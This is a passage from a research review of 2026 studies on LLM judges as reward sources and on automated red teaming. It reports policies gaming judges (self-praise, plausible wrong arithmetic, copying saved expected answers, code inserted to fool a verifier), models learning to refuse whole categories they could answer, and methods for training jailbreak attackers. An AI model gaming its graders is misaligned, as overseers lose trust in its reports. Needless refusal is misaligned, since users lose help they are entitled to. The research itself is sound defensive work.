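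By the formula, the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers (1 − accuracy), even if the judge accepts everything, so the danger is greatest when the model is often wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where it started at 89%, no gap appeared. A developer can estimate the risk before training by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. In the main experiment this is 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51.

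Inflation was also not inevitable. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, it occurred in three of five runs.

### The same failure with reasoning allowed

The low accuracy makes Zhou's main result look somewhat artificial. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained even smaller models on the same dataset but let them write out their solutions. A separate, fixed judge supplied the reward.

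| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

*Results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps, from Wang.*

In one accepted answer, the policy correctly calculated that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these numbers up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1.

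Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training, but accuracy did not improve by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings of judge and policy. The smallest policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, did not improve detectably even when the answer key determined its rewards, so only the larger policy's results show that the judge limited improvement.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

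If the policy exploits one judge's quirks, judges from other companies should detect it, so Zhou had several other models judge the same answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

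*Results from one training run, from Zhou.*

The policy had trained only against the judge in the first row, but its wrong answers became more convincing to all the judges. A strict panel, which passes an answer only if all three members accept it, still passed 55% of the wrong answers and only 64% of the correct ones, so its verdict barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

Panels work when their members make different mistakes. If the three judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Each judge responded partly to how plausible an answer looked, and the policy had learned to produce plausible answers. Requiring more votes can raise how plausible an answer must look to be accepted, but no voting rule adds information about whether the arithmetic is right.

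Using the panel's verdict as the reward caused more harm. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, which had no part in that training, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before it and 85% after.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou next told the judge to recompute the answer itself and to reject the policy's answer if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. That share fell to 1.2% when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which remained visible throughout.

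With the children's pictures, a judge that reads a tidy solution ending in 31 may simply follow the solution and agree. A judge that has already written 41 can see that the answers differ. It will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of 7%. The judge told to recompute exceeded this limit tenfold, so it can't have been working independently of the answer it was shown.

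Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about equally well. The judge then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. When this method was used as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths barely changed.

The remedy relied on an unusually large difference in ability between policy and judge. The model solved 20% of the problems when it had to answer without reasoning, and 93% when it acted as the judge. A developer whose policy already reasons as well as it can won't have such a large difference to use. On programming problems, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

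The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Two correct replies to a customer's complaint may have hardly a word in common.

### Twelve rejections that cost a category

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that making the judge stricter to reduce false positives can do a different kind of damage. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7–8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was the better choice only if the model expected the judge to accept its answer more than half the time.

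At its standard threshold, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers. An answer then needed a probability of being correct above 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, having given it 0.96.

Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of these correctly before training, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other capitals of former states it had known, though it still answered questions about present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten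 the answers.

To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Other known former capitals that Llama refused |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 12 | 97% |

*Results from Yue and Vance.*

The 31% in the first row arises because the copied verdicts were strict in general. In a more lenient version, which accepted as many answers as an answer key would, refusals rose from 5% to 90% when the verdicts rejected the twelve.

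The policy learned to refuse the kinds of questions on which the judge most often rejected correct answers. Another judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained on OLMo's rewards refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

The usual measurements, accuracy and abstention rate, would not have revealed the loss, because the refusals were concentrated in a few categories. Yue and Vance compared the judge-trained models with models that had received random rejections and abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained models refused 25.5 whose answers they had known, and the others refused 26.6. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, because the judges had the same doubts.

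A developer can check for this before training by having the judge score answers known to be right and counting its rejections by category. If the airline's judge rejects most correct replies about musical instruments, the trained assistant will probably stop answering questions about cellos. After training, the developer should also count the assistant's refusals by category.

Yue and Vance studied the effect only in short factual answers. They looked for it in a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections there were not concentrated in particular categories, so it is still unknown whether the effect occurs in longer and less factual answers.

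### What a model can teach itself

Yue and Vance also tested a reward that needs no judge. Before training, the model answered each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

On a scale of 0 to 100, models trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below models trained with a real answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). They refused to answer questions on about 10% of the former capitals they had known. The method did worse in one of six combinations of model and dataset, where the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right number of matches.

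This seems to contradict Zhou, whose model ended up approving nearly everything it wrote, but the two models graded in different ways. Zhou's model judged whether finished answers were right, and training kept changing those answers. Yue and Vance's model produced its answer key before training began, so the policy could not influence it. Zhou's remedy works for a similar reason, since the judge reaches its answer independently.

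The two experiments differ more on how much the grader has to know. Zhou's limit on false positives depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. Yue and Vance found that the grader's knowledge hardly mattered. Even grading with an answer key or a much stronger model corrected only about one more answer in 100 on new questions. Their models mainly learned when to abstain, and the variation among a model's 32 answers already shows how uncertain it is. When the model has to answer, as in Zhou's experiment, a vote among answers of which 80% are wrong would probably be a poor answer key.

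The two studies also reached different conclusions about wrong answers that a judge accepts. In Zhou's experiment, the harm spread to new problems. Yue and Vance's models mostly memorized each wrong answer for its own question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. This is probably because Zhou's model wrote some working with each answer and could learn a convincing way of presenting it, while Yue and Vance's models gave answers of two or three words, which leave little style to learn. When Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded long answers, their models did give longer answers to new questions.

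In both cases, self-grading mainly taught the model to use abilities it already had, and neither result is evidence that a model can keep improving by judging itself.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model that judges its own work may also favor it just because the work is its own. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other AI judges had scored as almost equally good. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer whichever answer was shown first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

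Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%. Having the models choose separately on accuracy, clarity and three other qualities, then taking the majority choice, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

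Other tests found a more uniform bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every medical judge it tested ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to style or content rather than the model's name. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found the bias even on criteria that a program could check. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer was their own. Panels of judges reduced this bias but did not remove it.

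Self-preference matters less in self-rewarding training than in comparisons between different models. If the judge compares four answers that all come from the policy, a constant bonus for its own work raises every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. The bias can change the ranking when the answers come from different models, such as when a developer uses a model to decide whether its successor is better. Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

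### Written scoring rubrics

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, instead of asking for an overall score. A rubric for a luggage question might give 5 points for stating the deadline for claims, 3 for linking to the claim form and 2 for not promising a refund. A reply that states the deadline and doesn't promise a refund, but leaves out the link, would score 7 out of 10.

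Rubrics can fail because the judge applies them badly or because they leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI separated these causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

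They measured how often all three outside models rated a criterion as unmet when the policy had just begun to earn credit for it. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or credited claims that the answer implied but did not state. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about one-seventh as often.

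A strong judge did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the three outside models preferred the trained policy's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain. Under the airline's rubric, a judge might give 5 points to a reply that states the wrong deadline, and nothing would penalize three paragraphs of irrelevant advice. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. However, no human raters compared these answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once with each setup.

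Policies also learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that wrote in its answers that they were correct and complete. The judge gave these answers an average rubric score of 0.83. When the judge regraded them under instructions to quote evidence for each criterion and give no credit for such claims alone, the average fell to 0.42.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to study how a policy learns to exploit them. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and recorded the score without the bonus separately. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good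 answers.

On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. But in another experiment, a policy that had learned to praise itself scored slightly higher than the original on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also relies on an AI judge. A developer who tests a policy with a similar judge may therefore miss the problem.

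Several simple defenses help somewhat. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes any one criterion harder to exploit. This raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to simulate how a policy would exploit a rubric, then repair the rubric before training starts.

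Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped rising at about the time the outside models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

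### Adding checks that cannot be persuaded

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) ran systems in which one model rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score on tasks such as contract review. In one case, the rewritten instructions made the agent begin every explanation with terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts. Wahi recommends letting fixed checks, such as a program that compares numbers, overrule the judge. Confident wording doesn't affect such checks.

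Rewording the judge's rubric four times brought no improvement. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. The evidence is thin, because that is a gain of about five of the 54 software projects in the test, and of three over the original rubric. Most of the reference scores also came from a model that Wahi had adjusted to match engineers' ratings.

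Wahi's system now rejects a change if it breaks the output format, adds too many examples or tells the agent to read files it shouldn't. It also reverses any change that lowers the measured pass rate. In about 50 rounds, these rules stopped or reversed 13 changes. One of the reversed changes had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But an AI judge determines the pass rate on some tasks, and on those the reversal rule is only as reliable as the judge.

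One set of 47 contract tests accidentally included a faulty case that no honest analysis could pass, yet some agents scored 100% because they had found saved copies of the expected answers. Without access to those files, one of these agents scored 68.1%. Wahi now deliberately includes an impossible case in each set of tests, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

When a verifier combines fixed checks with an AI judge, a model can still exploit the judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used a verifier of this kind as a training reward. An agent learned to insert increasingly complicated code into its actions, which led the judge to wrongly accept them. Adding a check on style stopped this behavior.

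Fixed checks can also test too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines problems in which a model should find a general rule behind some labelled examples. If the verifier checks only the labels, a model can pass by listing them without finding any rule. Strict rules can also reject correct answers worded differently from the answer key. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) therefore combines a fixed check with a learned model's graded score, to keep the check's stability while giving training more information than a pass or fail.

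## Experiments on automated attack and adversarial training

Automated red teaming deliberately uses one model to find another's weaknesses, which also happens unintentionally when a policy learns to fool its judge. A developer rewards the first model, the attacker, for finding prompts that make the second misbehave, then trains the second on the failures. This is meant to save a great deal of human work. The dataset that Anthropic released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for example, contains 38,961 attacks by human testers.

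### Attack, answer, judge

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) tested a DeepMind chatbot automatically. An attacker model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) marked the offensive answers. In adversarial training, the developer also trains the attacked model to handle the successful attacks properly, then repeats the process.

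In the airline's case, a judge marks every reply that gives out a passenger's booking details, and the airline trains its assistant to ask for proof of identity instead.

Perez and colleagues first used a language model as the attacker without training it for the task, having it continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and the classifier marked more than 18,000 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as the reward. The best attacker got an offensive answer over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Most were probably variants of "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

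The attacker repeatedly exploited one weakness by asking questions about invisibility. Training the chatbot on these questions would mostly teach it to talk politely about that topic. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the attacker's questions more varied, but fewer of them succeeded.

### Rewarding variety

OpenAI described the same trade-off two years later in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Automated attackers tended either to repeat strategies that were already known or to produce new ones that didn't work. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both variety and success by splitting the task in two. A language model first produced thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker then made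 several attempts at each goal, and from the second attempt on it earned roughly

reward = success × difference from its earlier attempts

The reward also included a mild penalty for length. Because the terms are multiplied, repeating a successful attack earns almost nothing. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 for both earns 0.36. Beutel and colleagues removed the part of each attack that reflected its goal before measuring the difference, so the attacker couldn't increase its reward by using the same technique on a new topic.

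| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with an earlier "curiosity" reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| Trained on varied goals, one attempt each | 89% | 0.31 |
| Trained on varied goals, several attempts, credit for new styles | 79% | 0.48 |

*Attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, from Beutel and colleagues. Higher variety scores mean less similar attacks.*

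The last attacker's attacks were about ten times as varied, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. Results also differed considerably between training runs, and the attackers mostly did not pursue the goals they were given. They earned their reward by getting the model to produce unsafe text that triggered OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The attackers that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time on the test written for each goal.

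### One model on both sides

A fixed target also encourages the attacker to repeat itself, because a trick that works once keeps working. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which removes that incentive by training a single model as both attacker and defender at the same time.

In each round, the attacker receives a harmful or harmless request. It rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender answers. Both reason in private before they write. A judge model, WildGuard, then decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it was a refusal. The defender gains points for avoiding harm, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's score on these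 is the negative of the defender's, but it also gains points for keeping the request's original intent. Training then updates the model in both roles, so a trick stops earning the attacker points once the defender has learned to resist it.

The harmless requests are essential. Without them, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

| Test | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
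| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% → 37.2% | 67.5% → 21.4% |
| Attack success, "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 21.7% → 10.6% | 54.0% → 23.9% |
| Attack success, HarmBench with disguised requests | 13.1% → 6.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% → 96.9% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% → 96.3% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Win rate on general instructions, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9% → 38.1% | 24.7% → 21.4% |

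*Results before and after Self-RedTeam training, from Liu and colleagues.*

These improvements are large, but smaller than the paper's headline figure of "up to 95%". Llama's failure rate fell by about 95% on undisguised harmful requests, from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a Qwen defender on a fixed set of attacks. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the version trained against a changing attacker. The two versions defended equally well against the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks. The WildJailbreak results may overstate both versions' robustness, because the seed requests for their training came from the same collection.

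Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general ability. When Liu and colleagues trained the self-play version without these conversations, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded only 27.2% of the time, but the win rate on general instructions fell to 21.0%.

Self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30% of its attacks.

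### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In their simplified game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and 0 or more for any other safe answer. The attacker tries to minimize that score. According to the theorem, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at equilibrium.

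To prove this, suppose that one prompt still gets an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker can send that prompt every time, so the defender's average score must be −1. But a defender that refused everything would score 0, so the defender could do better by switching, and the players are not at equilibrium.

The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The trained Qwen model was evidently far from equilibrium, since 37% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against it. "Safe" means only that the judge gives a score of at least 0.

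The theorem also doesn't rule out a useless defender. If refusal is the best possible answer to some prompt, the attacker can send only that prompt while the defender refuses everything. Neither can improve on a score of 0, so this is also an equilibrium. To address this, Liu and colleagues add a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and they argue that the theorem still holds "verbatim". This isn't quite right, because the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. The proof can be repaired by using a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest safely, but it must then assume that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

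### Training the judge as well

The judge in Self-RedTeam never changes, so the model being trained can keep exploiting the judge's mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, each as a separate model. The defender's reward depends on how the judge classifies its answer: −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal, and 1 for a safe answer that also helps the user.

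After ten rounds, attacks from JailbreakBench succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%, and the defender's scores on reasoning tests hardly changed. The judge of the same size was already 97.0% accurate and improved to 98.2%, so its training probably contributed little to the defender's gains. The 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2%, which is still poor for a choice among three categories.

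Nobody knows whether these judges moved closer to human judgment. Their training labels came from a majority vote of other AI models, and the test set included only answers on which two labelling methods agreed, so it left out many doubtful cases. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify the judge's errors from one round to the next.

The evidence on variety is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacks scored 0.588 for variety when the attacker trained in the full loop with a penalty for repetition. The score was 0.514 without the penalty, 0.156 without the loop and 0.004 without either. The attacker trained with neither succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model but less than 3% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6.6% for the attacker trained with both. A high success rate can therefore mean only that the attacker has found one weakness in one model.

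### Goals the attacker has not trained on

Most automated attackers look for content such as insults or criminal advice, because classifiers for these already exist. A developer whose model writes software worries about other problems, such as code that leaks data. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained at NVIDIA that takes a plain description of its goal. A larger model turns the description into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for judging success.

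The attacker's success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on new kinds. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new kinds. Fixed programs, most of them simple pattern checks, measured success on the new goals. The attacker had never trained against these programs, so it can't have learned to exploit them. In earlier trials where such a program supplied the reward, the attacker exploited it more often.

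Some of what the attacker learned was general, but most of its skill did not carry over. It never succeeded on a few new goals because the larger model had changed those goals while rewriting them. Adding a reward for variety helped some runs and ruined others. Padmakumar and colleagues have not yet used the attacks to train a defender.

### Repairing the reward model first

The defender is trained on scores from a reward model, which can miss the same failures as the defender. If the airline's assistant gives out booking details and its reward model scores those replies highly, further training will make the assistant leak them more often. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which both models fail together.

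The attacker, called the Safety Mentor, builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a task and a tactic. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each attack. The policy responds to the attack, and an AI judge scores its response from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Separately, the reward model scores the Safety Mentor's two answers, which shows whether the reward model can recognize the harmful one.

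| Policy's response | Reward model's view of harmful text | What the case is used to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Scores it too highly | Reward model |
| Harmful | Scores it low, correctly | Policy |
| Harmful | Scores it too highly | Both |

After a successful attack, the program becomes more likely to reuse the same ingredients and others in the same category. One success can raise an ingredient's weight by up to 40%, and a cap stops any single ingredient from dominating.

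The repair first trains the reward model on preference pairs that favor the safe answer. It then uses the repaired reward model to train the policy on the prompts that had made it fail. If the policy had been trained first, the unrepaired reward model would have rewarded some of the behavior the training was meant to remove. Both stages include general examples, to preserve ability, and harmless requests that look harmful, to limit over-refusal.

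Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. They first trained the policy for helpfulness with ordinary RLHF. They then put one copy through ARES and another through the same two-stage repair, but with 10,800 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset, instead.

| Test | Original | After ordinary RLHF | General safety data | ARES |
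|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, RedTeam | 27% | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 76% | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 66% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | 69% | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 11% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Knowledge, MMLU | 57% | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 82% | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| Truthfulness, TruthfulQA | 69% | 75% | 71% | 73% |
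| Win rate, AlpacaEval | 49.2% | 52.0% | 50.9% | 51.8% |

*Results from Liang and colleagues.*

With only 4,000 attacks, ARES did better than the general data on every safety test, even the one drawn from the same collection as that data. It did little harm to the model's other abilities. ARES scored 8 points higher on MMLU than ordinary RLHF, but RLHF had lowered the original model's score by 9 points, so ARES left knowledge about the same as in the original model.

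Aiming the attacks at known weaknesses seems to account for much of the advantage. When the program chose its ingredients at random, the HarmBench score was 88%, the same as with the general data. Repairing the reward model also seems to matter. A version that repaired only the policy, using 3,000 successful attacks, reached 86% on HarmBench, while the full method reached 91% with 2,000 attacks. The policy-only version still beat three earlier attack methods, which scored 81–83% and caused more over-refusal.

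Liang and colleagues then attacked the repaired model again, and the rate at which the program found weaknesses fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This is good evidence that the repair worked on the attacks it targeted, but the second round used the same kinds of attack as the first. The remaining failures mostly involved ambiguous requests, and Liang and colleagues expect that eliminating these failures would make the model refuse too much.

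Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of the "safe" ones and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. However, those verdicts were on answers from before the repair, and Zhou's experiments showed that a judge can be wrong much more often after training. The risk is smaller here because the policy trained against the reward model rather than the judge.

### Attacks from outside the loop

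A defender is tested most easily by the attacker it trained with. Liu and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam's defenders, which had trained on single messages, against X-Teaming, a program that plans an attack over several messages. X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 76% to 66% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-parameter one. The defenders did better against two programs that attack with a single message, whose success rates fell by 38–51% on the larger model.

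In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft found a similar gap. Their training lowered attack success against a Qwen2.5 7B defender from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which were collected from real users. The attacker had settled on a narrow set of framings, which the team thinks may be why the defender did badly on unfamiliar ones. Two techniques for making the attacker's wording less predictable did not solve the problem, since an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy. The team suggests rewarding new strategies directly or adding jailbreaks from other sources.

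Adversarial training also requires a strong attacker. A defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker was more robust than one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker. When both sides started untrained, the defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. A developer who tracked only the attack success rate would see it fall and might conclude that the model had become safe. Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a strong attacker. One such model succeeded against GPT-4.1 only about 14% of the time.

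Training against several defenders at once is another way to get more varied attacks. Tan and colleagues found that this made their attacker more effective, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses it at production scale. Any reported success warrants caution, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that many published defenses fail against attackers who adapt to them.

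### Refusing harmless requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains over-refusal as a side effect of how models learn to refuse. Harmful training requests also contain harmless words and phrases, and the model learns to associate those with refusal. If every attack on the airline's assistant mentions a spouse, the assistant may start turning away a customer who wants to add her husband to a booking.

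Adversarial training can make a model stop answering harmless requests. Liu and colleagues applied latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, to Llama 3.1 8B. Afterward it was almost impossible to get harmful output from the model, but the share of XSTest's harmless requests that it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Developers usually reduce wrongful refusals by including harmless requests in training, which works fairly well. When Liang and colleagues left them out of ARES, wrongful refusals rose from 10% to 19%, but the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT also rose, from 97% to 99%, so a developer who measured only safety would have chosen the model trained without them. Reasoning before answering may also help. Self-RedTeam's version of Llama answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests with private reasoning and 52.8% without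 it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) proposes training a model to consider the harmful readings of an ambiguous request without letting them determine the answer.

Published over-refusal rates may not be reliable. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam raised the share of XSTest requests that Qwen2.5 7B answered from 94.8% to 96.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues list a fall in that share from 95.6% to 82.8%, but they took their figures from a 2025 comparison that may have used an earlier version of the method. The airline would do better to test its assistant on real customers' questions, especially those that resemble attacks.

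### Can this replace human testers?

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) compared an automated attacker with human participants who tried to provoke toxic answers. The attacker many times got answers that a classifier rated more likely toxic than not, while the participants never did. This suggests that automated attack can replace human testers, but the participants had no special training, and some of the attacker's successes were the classifier's mistakes. For example, when Llama 2 politely explained that cats cannot be friends with humans, the classifier gave the answer a 99% probability of being toxic.

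Perez and colleagues compared questions from their automated attackers with questions from people paid to provoke a chatbot. One trained attacker matched the people in variety and success. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the automated ones, which suggests that people and programs find different failures. Perez and colleagues recommend using both.

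People also supplied much of the automated attackers' starting material. Beutel and colleagues took their jailbreak goals from requests that human red teamers had written for Anthropic, and Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on conversations with paid human attackers. These methods produce more and stronger attacks of known kinds far more cheaply than people could, but they are much less likely to find a kind of harm that nobody has described.

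The judge limits what the assistant learns in the same way. Suppose the airline's judge counts a reply as a leak only if it contains a booking number. An attacker that gets the assistant to reveal when a passenger will be away from home gets no reward, so the assistant never learns to keep that private, however many rounds the loop runs. As a partial check, Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better on most safety tests even when WildGuard did the scoring. This makes it unlikely that the model merely learned one judge's quirks, but both judges could still miss the same harm.

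OpenAI uses outside experts in fields such as natural science, cybersecurity and regional politics to widen the search for failures. After the experts report their findings, people decide whether each case breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. A developer can check whether human testers still add anything by having them attack the model after the automated loop stops finding failures. The testers should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, since a harm missing from the judge's definition will appear only there.

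## Experiments on local repairs to a model or its instructions

Adversarial training updates the whole model, even when only one thing is wrong with it. If the airline's assistant quotes last year's baggage allowance, the airline would rather correct only that answer. It can edit the model's weights, use a filter to check inputs and outputs, or change the model's written instructions. All three can fix a targeted failure, but editing the weights is much less reliable than early tests suggested.

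### Changing a stored fact

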